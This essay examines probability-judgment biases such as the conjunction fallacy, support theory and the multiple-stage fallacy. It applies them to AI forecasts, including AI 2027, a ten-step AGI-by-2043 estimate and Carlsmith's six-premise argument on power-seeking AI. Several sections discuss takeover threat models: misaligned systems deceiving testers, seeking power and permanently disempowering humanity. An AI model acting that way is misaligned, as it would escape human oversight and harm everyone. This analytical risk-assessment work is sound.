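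Asking for numbers of people made an even bigger difference. None of 20 students made the error when asked how many of 200 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and active feminists. Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar effect with heart attacks. When they asked for percentages of the men surveyed, 65% of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When they asked for numbers out of 100 men, 25% of students made this error, and only 11% did if they also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

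Hertwig and Gigerenzer think that asking "how many" works because the phrase has only a mathematical meaning. Tversky and Kahneman think it works because people who picture a group can see that one set of men contains the other. A reader can use the method without settling the dispute. For the election chain, she could imagine 100 elections in which somebody makes a convincing fake, then ask in how many the fake would reach most voters, and in how many of those it would also change the result.

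Reading "probable" as "plausible" cannot explain all of the errors. The forecasters in Istanbul chose from a scale of percentages, which is hard to mistake for a scale of plausibility. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments did not use the word "probable". Students chose a sequence of colours and could win $25 if it came up in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front. The shorter sequence comes up whenever the longer one does, but 65% of the students who played for real money bet on the longer one, apparently because green was the more common colour.

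Marshall and Meins found the same kind of mistake in a game where students could have calculated the answer. A single player wins by drawing a chip of the right colour from a bag in which a quarter of the chips are that colour, so the probability of winning is 0.25. A team of two wins only if both players draw the right colour. One has a bag like the single player's, and the other has a bag in which three quarters of the chips are the right colour, so the team's probability is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. In the three groups of students, 60%, 55% and 72% thought the team was more likely to win. When both team members had bags like the single player's, the rates were 31%, 43% and 43%. A strong link can apparently make people overlook how weak the link beside it is, even when they can see both probabilities.

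Paying people for correct answers helps a little, and thinking aloud may too. Across experiments with 3,276 participants in total, about 55% of people avoided the conjunction fallacy when they were paid for correct answers, compared with about 45% when they were not. Larger payments worked no better than small ones. In Marshall and Meins's third study, students made an average of 1.82 errors out of three about fictional people when thinking aloud, down from 2.11, but thinking aloud made no clear difference to the chip game. The small improvement may have another cause, because the students always thought aloud in the second round, on descriptions of different people.

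### A joint experiment and its replication

Hertwig and Kahneman also disagreed about the word "and". "We invited friends and colleagues" means everybody in either group got an invitation. If some people read "bank tellers and feminists" that way, they are right to give it a higher number than "bank tellers". Hertwig and Kahneman designed experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, instead of exchanging critiques.

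Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, asked people how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. Separate groups judged the bank tellers, the feminists and the combination. Hertwig proposed the clearer wording "bank tellers and are feminists" and predicted that it would remove the conjunction effect, while Kahneman predicted that the effect would remain. They also asked about James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family, who seems a likely artist and an unlikely Republican.

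Each man was right in some conditions. In the first experiment, participants also estimated an unrelated category, such as high school teachers. The effect appeared for Linda but not for James, and the clearer wording made no difference. The second experiment had no unrelated category, and the effect disappeared with the clearer wording. This surprised Kahneman. In the third, participants first ranked five unrelated categories, and the effect returned for both characters. Kahneman suggested afterwards that comparing categories encourages people to match stereotypes, while a single question makes them read carefully. Hertwig replied that a researcher can make the effect appear or disappear by choosing the other categories.

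Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test online with 1,032 participants. They preregistered the study, which means that they recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Like the second of the original experiments, it had no unrelated categories. These are the average estimates out of 100:

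| Study | Bank tellers | Bank tellers "and" feminists | Bank tellers "and are" feminists | Republicans | Republicans "and" artists | Republicans "and are" artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, experiment 1 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 | 28.9 | 33.1 | 32.0 |
| Experiment 2 | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 | 19.8 | 42.7 | 20.0 |
| Experiment 3 | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 | 12.7 | 22.9 | 21.4 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 15.6 |

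The Linda result replicated with both wordings, which counts against Hertwig's explanation. It also replicated without any categories to compare, which counts against Kahneman's explanation for his surprise. The James result did not replicate. Participants correctly gave slightly lower numbers for Republican artists than for Republicans.

Chandrashekar and colleagues point out that James fits his stereotype less well than Linda fits hers. Participants thought 58 of 100 people like Linda would be feminists, but only 36 of 100 people like James would be artists. They also thought James was more likely to be a Republican than Linda was to be a bank teller. Earlier research had also found the error most common when one part of a combination seems very likely and the other very unlikely. If the same holds for stories about AI, a scenario will mislead readers most when it combines a step that fits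 their picture of AI with one they would otherwise doubt. For example, a reader who easily imagines a scheming machine may not think enough about whether any company would give it the access it needs.

### Chains, routes and missing branches

People can avoid the conjunction fallacy and still put a combination much too high. In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel studied choices between bets like these:

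- drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles are red, which has a probability of 50%
- drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% are red, putting it back each time, which has a probability of 48%
- drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag in which 10% are red, which has a probability of 52%

People tended to prefer the second bet to the first and the first to the third, the reverse of the correct order. They seem to start from the 90% or the 10% and adjust too little for the seven draws. The second bet is like a chain of likely links, and the third is like a harm that could happen by many unlikely routes. Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging by scenarios has the same bias, because it favours the success of a careful plan over its failure, which can happen in many unlikely ways. A company's account of how its safeguards will work is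 a plan of this kind.

People also neglect whatever a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested this with a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace a failure back to its possible causes. Theirs showed why a car might fail to start, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, the engine, vandalism and all other problems. People who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to "other problems" on average. Another group saw a diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Those failures now belonged under "other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47%, but the average answer was 14%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated how much was missing.

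Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a general account of such results. They propose that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is then

P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)),

where *s* is the support for each description. Unpacking a description into particular cases tends to increase its support, because the cases remind people of possibilities or make them more vivid. In one of their experiments, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause at 58% on average. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73%.

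Suppose a listener's support for "AI causes a disaster this decade" is 1 and her support for "it does not" is 9, so she judges the probability of disaster to be 10%. If a speaker lists several kinds of disaster and her support for the first description doubles, her judged probability rises to about 18%. If he instead lists several ways the decade could pass safely and her support for the second description doubles, it falls to about 5%. She may have learned nothing new in either case. With either kind of list, she therefore needs to check whether the items are possibilities she had failed to count.

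Adding a step between a cause and its effect can also make the connection look weaker. Stephan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolating Causal Mechanisms*, showed participants the same data on how often a cause and an effect occurred together. Some participants believed the connection was direct, and others learned that it ran through an intermediate step. Those who knew about the step judged the effect less likely to follow from the cause. This is a mistake, because the data already included any failures of the intermediate step. Someone makes the same mistake if he reads that a fake lowered a candidate's support by two points in a trial, learns that it worked by changing beliefs, and then assumes the effect was smaller because not everybody believes fakes.

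This seems to conflict with the Istanbul result, where an extra step raised the estimate. One plausible reason is that the Istanbul forecasters had no data on how often the superpowers break off relations, so the invasion gave them a new reason to expect a break, while Stephan and colleagues' participants already had the overall rate, so the extra step only reminded them of one more thing that could fail. Forecasters who must estimate the probability of every stage may also give each one a middling value, which makes the product too low.

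### When a slippery slope is a reasonable argument

In a slippery-slope argument, someone opposes a first step on the grounds that it will lead to a bad outcome. In *The Psychological Mechanism of the Slippery Slope Argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011) treat this as an ordinary argument about consequences, which can be strong or weak, though textbooks often list it as a fallacy. The argument's strength depends on how bad the outcome would be and how much more likely the first step makes it.

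They also propose that some slopes are real because accepting a new case into a category shifts the category's boundary, which makes the next case seem closer to it. Their three experiments supported this mechanism. A slope is therefore more believable if each case resembles the one before and people decide new cases by comparing them with old ones. A fixed rule, such as a legal limit that only a new law can change, makes a slope less believable.

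The passive route to loss of control is a slope of this kind. A company that lets an AI system approve small refunds may later let it approve large ones, then contracts, because each permission resembles the last. Evidence on whether companies widen permissions step by step, and how often they withdraw them, would help test this argument. Opponents of regulation also make slippery-slope arguments, such as the claim that licences for the largest AI models will end in government control of ordinary software. They need similar evidence on whether regulators have tended to extend licences from a few large firms to everyone else.

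### "AI 2027" as a detailed scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents speed up its research. Chinese spies steal one of its models, and a later system turns out to be misaligned. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the company keeps racing and AI eventually kills almost everyone, and another in which the company slows down and people stay in control.

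Kokotajlo and his co-authors explain that they wrote in such detail because working out a complete story helped them notice questions and connections they had missed, and because concrete predictions allow people to check later who was right. These are good reasons to write a scenario, but they do not make the story more probable. Tversky and Kahneman similarly accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but warn that relying on them to estimate probabilities can be highly misleading.

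Most of the story's details could be wrong without affecting the outcome. The theft, for example, could happen a year later or not at all. It is therefore a poor objection to the scenario that all of its details are very unlikely to come true together, even though thirty independent details at 90% each would all hold only about 4% of the time. The outcome depends on four links: AI comes to do most AI research, the resulting systems are misaligned, their developers deploy them anyway, and nobody stops them in time. A critic has to show that one of these links is improbable, and a supporter needs evidence for each from outside the story.

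None of the experiments described above involved AI, so applying them to *AI 2027* is an inference. They suggest that readers will overestimate how likely the story's path is, because each event gives such a good reason for the next. Both endings also branch off late from the same path, so a reader comparing them may forget possibilities that the story leaves out. Forgetting that progress might stall long before the split would make catastrophe seem too likely, while forgetting that people might lose control gradually, without any system seeking power, would make it seem too unlikely. The experiments do not show which error would be larger.

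Researchers could easily run a direct test by asking three groups for the probability of an AI catastrophe by a given date. The first group would read nothing beforehand, the second would read *AI 2027*, and the third would read an equally detailed story in which progress stalls. If each story moved estimates towards its own ending by about the same amount, readers would probably be responding more to the detail than to the evidence. A single reader can run a similar check by writing down her estimate before she starts. If it has risen by the end, she should be able to name a link for which she now has better evidence or a route to catastrophe she had not considered.

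## Forecasts that multiply stages, and the charge that they mislead

Someone who knows that detailed stories seem more probable than they are may try to correct for this by listing a story's stages, giving each a probability and multiplying the probabilities together. The result can be much too low. The best-known example is Nate Silver's forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination.

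### Silver's six stages

Silver published the forecast on his website, FiveThirtyEight, in August 2015 under the title "Trump's Six Stages of Doom". Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the stages Silver thought Trump would have to survive: "free-for-all", "heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "winnowing", "delegate accumulation" and "endgame", when party leaders might try to stop him. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance of surviving each, which comes to about 2% for all six.

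By late March 2016 Trump had survived the first four stages. His chance of surviving the other two was 25% by Silver's numbers and 75% in prediction markets, where people bet on events, and he went on to win the nomination.

Trump's win is weak evidence against the forecast, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The gap in March is better evidence, because it is between Silver's numbers for the last two stages and the view of people who had watched the first four. In Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*, Peter Bruce finds two faults in the method. First, the number of stages was arbitrary, and at 50% each, four stages would have given 6% and eight would have given 0.4%. Second, success at one stage changes the odds at the next, and by the endgame the party leaders' chance of stopping Trump was far below 50%. The result is also very sensitive to the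 inputs, since raising each stage from 50% to 70% would have raised Trump's chance from 2% to 12%.

In a May 2016 review of his mistake, Silver wrote that his early numbers were "subjective odds", or educated guesses, and did not come from a statistical model, as Grindley reports in *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right*. He thought 10% or 15% would have been reasonable, according to a passage quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016). Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* recounts that he had once criticised experts for being too sure that Herman Cain, another Republican outsider, would lose. Cain dropped out a month later, and Silver thought he had "over-learned" the lesson.

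The polling analyst Sam Wang was not convinced by the revised number, remarking in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016) that it was high enough to reduce the embarrassment and low enough to keep Silver credible. In *Did data journalism lose* (2016), he suggests that FiveThirtyEight was slow to give up the six-stage theory because its staff disliked Trump. If he is right, better arithmetic would not have corrected the forecast, because the polls already showed Trump ahead and Silver discounted them.

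### Three ways to get a number that is too low

Yudkowsky used Silver's forecast to explain what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He gives three reasons why multiplying the probabilities of the stages tends to give too low an estimate.

One problem is that forecasters do not update enough on the earlier stages, although each probability should be conditional on them. When Silver considered in August 2015 how Trump would do at collecting delegates the next spring, he was probably picturing the Trump he knew then, whom he expected to fail. He should have pictured a Trump who had already survived four stages and proved Silver wrong each time. Yudkowsky adds that knowing the rule is not enough, because people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one.

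Forecasters also leave out alternative routes, so some of the stages they list are not necessary. Trump collected so many delegates that the convention fight in Silver's last stage never took place. Yudkowsky doubts that this omission contributed much to Silver's error, but says he has often seen it elsewhere.

Finally, people tend to give every stage a middling number. At 70% per stage, five stages give 17%, ten give 3% and twenty give 0.08%. The markets' 75% in March 2016 must have meant something like an 80% chance of enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Either number would have sounded overconfident to a reader who knew how often experts are too sure of themselves. A motivated sceptic can also keep adding stages until the product is as low as he wants.

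Anyone can check a particular forecast for missing routes, and can at least ask what each probability assumes. The claim that people lean towards middling numbers is about psychology, and Yudkowsky offers no data on how strong the tendency is. One reader replied that he saw no evidence that this happens very often, and that he worried more about people whose badly thought-out models make them overconfident.

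Yudkowsky advises never using the method. This goes further than his reasons support, because all three errors are errors in choosing what to multiply. The name "multiple-stage fallacy" makes this easy to forget. A critic who sees a list of stages can cite the name and feel he has refuted the forecast without finding a mistake in it.

### Kaufman's reply

Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Yudkowsky called it an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman answers the charges one by one in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

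His probabilities were conditional, as he had explained in a footnote. His number for the cryonics company going out of business, for example, covered only cases in which society had not already collapsed. He thought running a simulation of him was unlikely to cost too much, because a world that had reached that stage would probably have very cheap computers. He left out alternative routes because he thought they added almost nothing, and he put the chance of physical revival, without scanning and simulating the brain, at under 0.1%. He also wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he had chosen a probability above which he would sign up.

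Kaufman accepts part of the criticism. His first version had so many categories of "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure, which he later reduced. He also agrees that it is very hard to imagine having seen several surprising things happen, and he treats this as a reason to take such forecasts less seriously. A reader of Yudkowsky's post illustrates the difficulty using Kaufman's numbers, which gave a person only about a 3% chance of being frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that did happen, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. A large industry would also pay for research into revival, so nearly all the later failures would become less likely. Kaufman would have had to think through explanations like this for about 30 events.

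Kaufman's defence shows that Yudkowsky should have said which numbers he thought were wrong, but it does not show that the numbers were right.

### Lists of things that must go right

The same method can make AI look too dangerous. Some pessimists argue that dozens of things will change when AI systems become more powerful than people, and that developers will have to handle every one correctly on the first attempt. Suppose there are 24 such changes, and a reader gives the developers a 95% chance of handling each one. If she multiplies, the chance that all 24 go right is 0.95²⁴, or about 29%, which makes disaster look 71% likely. If the true chance of success were 90%, she would have to give the developers a 99.6% chance with each change to get that answer, and few people would dare to say that about a new technology.

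Image generators can make pictures people enjoy because the same training improves many skills together, such as knowing what hands look like, what birds look like and which colours go together. Someone could once have argued in the same way that computers would never make such pictures, since a program could fail to learn any one of these skills. But developers could keep improving the bad early generators because a bad picture does little damage. The pessimists argue that a powerful misaligned system might not allow a second attempt.

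The disagreement is therefore about whether one general method would solve most of the 24 problems together, and whether developers can practise on weaker systems whose mistakes people would survive. Listing more problems does not help answer either question.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* defines a disjunctive risk model as one in which any of several conditions is enough for disaster. The list of 24 is such a model. Assigning a middling probability to each item pushes the overall forecast towards disaster, just as it pushes the forecast for a list of steps to harm towards safety. A reader should be equally suspicious of both. She should ask whether the harm could happen without one of the listed steps. If the list is of ways to fail, she should ask whether each failure would really be fatal, and whether people who had avoided the first ten would be better than average at avoiding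 the eleventh.

She can also split one item in two and see whether her answer changes. If a stage has a 50% chance and she divides it into two equally likely parts, each part must have a conditional probability of about 71%. If she gives both parts 50%, she has halved her forecast without learning anything. Kaufman gives a similar example with alternatives. Someone who puts the chance of war at 50%, and also puts war with Russia and war with China at 50% each, is inconsistent unless he thinks the two wars would only happen together.

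### Does splitting a forecast make it more accurate?

Researchers have mostly studied decomposition as a way to estimate quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that estimating the parts of a quantity and multiplying them improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very uncertain about it. For other quantities, decomposition often made estimates less accurate.

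This gives only limited support to multiplying the probabilities of stages. When people estimate a quantity in parts, an overestimate of one part can cancel an underestimate of another. But if a forecaster tends to give middling probabilities to likely stages, the estimates will all be too low and their errors won't cancel. Ten probabilities that are each a tenth too low give a product that is 65% too low.

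The evidence from forecasting tournaments is thinner. One former participant in the Good Judgment Project, which ran a large team of volunteer forecasters, recalled that its top forecasters broke questions into stages "all the time". A reader quoted this in reply to Yudkowsky. This is one person's memory, and even if it is accurate, those forecasters might have done as well without the method.

Kaufman points to businesses that estimate what share of people will pass each step on the way to a purchase and then multiply those shares. He says this works much better than guessing the overall share. But a business can count how many people pass each step and soon finds out whether its forecast was right, while people forecasting a catastrophe from AI can do neither.

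Every stage after the first also needs a conditional forecast, which is harder to score than an ordinary one because it can't be checked if the condition never comes true. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and puts conditional questions first among the remaining challenges. A useful experiment would give forecasters settled questions whose answers they do not know. Some forecasters would answer each question whole, others in three stages and others in ten. If the overall probabilities fell as the number of stages rose, the drop would measure the bias Yudkowsky describes.

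### Ten steps to transformative AI by 2043

The most detailed use of the method for AI timelines is Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They wrote it for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The contest required more than that: AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this "transformative AGI" and set the cost at $25 an hour. Their probabilities are conditional on the earlier steps:

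| Step, to happen by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for it to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 for an hour of one person's work | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and make them in large numbers | 60% |
| Companies massively expand the production of chips and power | 46% |
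| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by advising people to slow down | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

They calculated some of these numbers. For the 16%, they estimated how much computing the human brain does and gave an 80% chance that AGI would need between a ten-thousandth of that and ten thousand times as much. They judged today's hardware to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and expected it to improve by no more than about a hundredfold. For depressions, they assumed one every 200 years, or about a 10% chance in 20 years, and a 50% chance that a depression would delay AGI past 2043, which gives the step a 5% chance of failing. They acknowledge that the 60% for algorithms is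 closer to a guess.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and ask whether they have left out parallel paths or failed to make their probabilities conditional. They say they have done neither. Their steps do not assume a particular algorithm or design, and conditioning raises some of their probabilities and lowers others. In a world on the way to transformative AGI, they expect companies to build chip factories and power plants far faster than today, but they also expect more regulation and a higher risk of war and engineered pandemics.

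This answers two of Yudkowsky's three charges, but not the one about middling numbers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they aim to avoid extreme confidence unless there are good arguments for it. That is sensible for a single forecast but risky when multiplying ten. Their ten probabilities have a geometric mean of 58%. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%, which would require a geometric mean between 79% and 92% across ten steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought any answer above 10% would require unreasonably high probabilities. They may be right, but someone who avoids high numbers would find those probabilities unreasonable even if all ten steps were likely.

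Their estimate for war shows how hard it is to condition on earlier steps. Much of the 30% risk comes from a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which they expect would shut down most of the world's production of AI chips. But this step assumes that companies have already massively expanded chip production, and by then they might be making many more chips outside Taiwan. When a critic raised this, the two forecasters conceded that they might have relied too much on where chips are made today.

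The same critic objected that the list includes five events that could derail progress but no lucky events that could restore it. An international race could speed up AI, an expensive early AGI could supply scientific breakthroughs, or very fast economic growth could fund more investment. Suppose each has a 5% chance of bringing transformative AGI by 2043 in a world that would otherwise miss that date. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 14%. The first five steps have a joint probability of about 1%, so nearly all worlds would otherwise miss the date, and the total probability rises from 0.4% to about 14.5%. If each chance is 1% instead, the total is still 3.3%. The two forecasters agreed that including such events was reasonable and would give much higher numbers.

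The critic's 5% figures are guesses too, and he acknowledged that a lucky break would rarely be enough if most scenarios miss 2043 by decades. His calculation shows that the 0.4% depends heavily on treating all such luck as impossible, but not that 14.5% is the better forecast.

Another objection is that progress on one step can make up for a shortfall on another. Better algorithms need less computing, so AGI could arrive with fewer chips, and a very capable AI could do useful work with mediocre robots. A critic compared the forecast to asking whether the sum of five random quantities will be above its average. If each quantity is distributed symmetrically around its average, the answer is 50%. Requiring all five to be above average gives 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Making the probabilities conditional does not solve this, because the mistake is requiring all five. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do allow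 some trade-offs, since their cost step combines a range of computing needs with a range of hardware improvements. But it is hard to see why progress elsewhere could never make up for a shortfall in robots, for example.

### What had happened by late 2026

The forecast runs to 2043, so nobody can score it yet, but some of its steps can be compared with events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. A good tournament record, which Sanders has, is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster will be right about AI.

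The strongest evidence is about algorithms. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. These results are a good reason to raise the 60% for algorithms.

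They are weaker evidence about whether AI can learn faster than people. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were worried about tasks with slow and expensive feedback, such as driving. They contrasted these with chess and Go, where a program can play millions of games in a few hours and a computer can tell who won. Mathematics and programming are more like Go, because a computer can often check the answer.

Revenue affects the expansion of chips and power, which they thought would be hardest to finance if the return was uncertain. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that it was already $100 billion in July. Investors now have more reason to expect a return. But revenue does not show how much it costs to replace an hour of human work, so it is little help in assessing the 16%. None of these results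 concerns robots, war or pandemics.

They also do not contradict the forecast as a whole. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected "stunning advancements" by 2043, and one of their examples of what would not count is AI that is as intelligent as people and writes well-cited scientific papers but needs enormous computing resources. Todd also finds that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, which is what he and most forecasters expected. This is weak evidence about 2043, because even a forecaster who thought transformation likely by then could have expected small effects in 2026.

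Raising the number for algorithms alone from 60% to 95% would lift the forecast only from 0.4% to 0.6%, and it would repeat the error Yudkowsky found in Silver's forecast. If algorithms have improved faster than expected, the later steps should become more likely too, because better algorithms can reduce computing costs, speed up learning, help control robots and attract investment. If, for illustration, the first five numbers became 95%, 80%, 50%, 80% and 80%, and the five for derailments stayed the same, the forecast would be 9%, about 23 times the original forecast.

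Treating each forecast that AI has beaten as separate evidence for raising the numbers would be just as wrong. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last, and that his own forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. That one misjudgement would make a forecaster's estimates too low on many benchmarks at once. Direct evidence on the cost of replacing an hour of human work would be more useful than another beaten benchmark. If the step about that cost became certain and nothing else changed, the forecast would rise to 2.5%, more than any other single step could raise it.

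## Step-by-step estimates of catastrophe from AI

The best-known attempt to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of its steps is Joseph Carlsmith's argument about loss of control, which he wrote in 2021 while working at Open Philanthropy. Twelve reviewers and 21 superforecasters later gave their own probabilities for his premises, so readers can see which steps people disagree about.

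### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make plans and act on them, and understand what gaining power over people would let them do. Carlsmith estimated how likely each premise was to come true by 2070, given all the earlier ones. The table compares his estimates with the reviewers' lowest and highest and with the superforecasters' medians. The superforecasters gave their final answers in May 2023.

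| Premise | Carlsmith | Reviewers | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 10% to 90% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
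| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 0.5% to 95% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 50% to 98% | 40% |
| **Overall** | **5%** | **0.00002% to over 77%** | **1%** |

The ranges leave out an anonymous reviewer who may have misread a premise. Another reviewer, Nate Soares, used a shorter version of the argument, so the ranges include only his first and overall estimates.

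Carlsmith expected planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many tasks, but allowed a 20% chance that companies would manage without them, for example by combining narrow, specialised systems. He found premise 3 hard to judge because training that rewards good behaviour does not directly control a system's aims, but testing should expose many dangerous systems before release unless they deceive their testers. For premise 5, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of all humanity being disempowered.

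He treats the result as very rough. When he tried low and high guesses for the premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, partly depending on his mood. He also admits that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the premises. Even if premises 1 and 2 were certain, the estimate would be only 9.9% with the other four unchanged. So he must have raised the probability of at least one of those four, or included routes to catastrophe that the six premises don't cover.

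### Where the forecasters part

The reviewers' highest overall estimate is more than three million times their lowest. The lowest comes from the philosopher David Thorstad, mostly because he gave premise 3 a 0.1% chance and premise 5 a 0.5% chance. If he had given both 40%, as Carlsmith did, and kept his other numbers, his estimate would have been 0.7%.

Two people can also reach the same estimate for opposite reasons. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both arrived at about 2%. Wallace thought these AI systems had only a 10% chance of arriving by 2070, but that a trillion dollars of damage was 95% likely if the first three premises held. The engineer put the systems' arrival at 90% and the damage at 10%, and expected people to learn from early accidents. News that powerful AI is arriving early should therefore raise Wallace's estimate far more than the engineer's.

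Multiplying the superforecasters' medians for the first four premises gives a 10% chance of a trillion dollars of damage, which is close to Carlsmith's 14%. The estimates differ more on the chance that such damage would end in existential catastrophe, which is 38% by Carlsmith's numbers and 2% by the superforecasters' medians.

Part of that gap is about values, since someone who expects AI systems to build a good future without people in charge could accept premise 5 and reject premise 6. Carlsmith wrote in October 2023 that he saw less reason to defer to forecasters on what is largely a question of ethics. The superforecasters' written arguments had not changed his mind much about the rest of the gap, and he doubted their record on questions about events decades away. He still counted their low estimates as some evidence against his own view.

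Todd found that superforecasters have underestimated AI progress, but this is a poor reason to dismiss them here. They were more confident than Carlsmith in premise 1. Their large disagreement with him is about whether people would recover from a disaster that has never happened, and nobody has a forecasting record on that.

### Which side needs many things to go right?

Soares and the forecaster Eli Lifland think that many things have to go right for humanity to keep control, and that one failure could be enough to lose it. They think Carlsmith's list gets this backwards by making catastrophe look like the outcome that needs many steps.

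In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares uses Carlsmith's shorter version, which has three premises. He gives an 85% probability to the AI systems arriving, 95% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 95% to existential catastrophe if both are true, for a combined probability of 77%. He suspects this is too low, because he made the estimates quickly and because a catastrophe could happen without all three premises holding, for instance if someone released a dangerous system by accident. Most of his hope is that the systems will take longer to arrive than he expects.

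Soares disagrees with Carlsmith partly about accidents. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to warn people in time. Soares thinks an AI system would need a narrow range of abilities to cause a disaster that was both very large and still possible to correct. A system below that range would do too little damage to frighten anyone, and one above it could kill everybody at once. He also expects governments and companies to respond badly to any warnings they get.

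Lifland compares the problem to a board game, in which good players aim for a position from which they are likely to win. For AI, that would be a world in which nobody is going to deploy a misaligned system that could take over. He argues that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether a particular system will escape control, and so to forget how many developers there may be. If 20 developers each have an independent 3% chance of releasing a system that could take over, there is a 46% chance that at least one of them does. Lifland's own estimates for the six premises give 30%, and he would put the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35% to 40%.

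The two ways of asking must give the same answer if the probabilities are right, since the chances of catastrophe and of avoiding it add up to 100%. Premise 4 is also about "some" deployed systems and premise 5 about their combined effect, so a reader who takes them literally has already counted every developer. Lifland may still be right that readers don't take them literally. But his way of asking can push estimates too high. The 46% figure is based on the assumptions that one bad release would be enough to cause a catastrophe and that the developers succeed or fail independently. If they all use the same reliable safety method, or if aligned AI systems can contain a single bad release, the danger is much smaller.

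Carlsmith replied to Lifland that the chance of reaching a good long-term state depends on many things outside his argument, such as people misusing AI systems that work as intended. He agreed that his report could say more about the need for a world in which nobody deploys dangerous systems.

In the report, Carlsmith accepts that his estimate could be affected by all three of Yudkowsky's mechanisms, which are updating too little on earlier premises, leaving out routes to catastrophe, and choosing middling numbers. He answers that a short list can also hide steps, and that some outcomes do require many things to happen. His three-premise version uses 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gives about 5%. He also rewrote the premises to be about avoiding catastrophe, and got a 95% chance of avoiding it. The agreement between these versions is weak evidence that the format did not affect his estimate,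 because he adjusted his numbers to be consistent and was already used to thinking in six premises.

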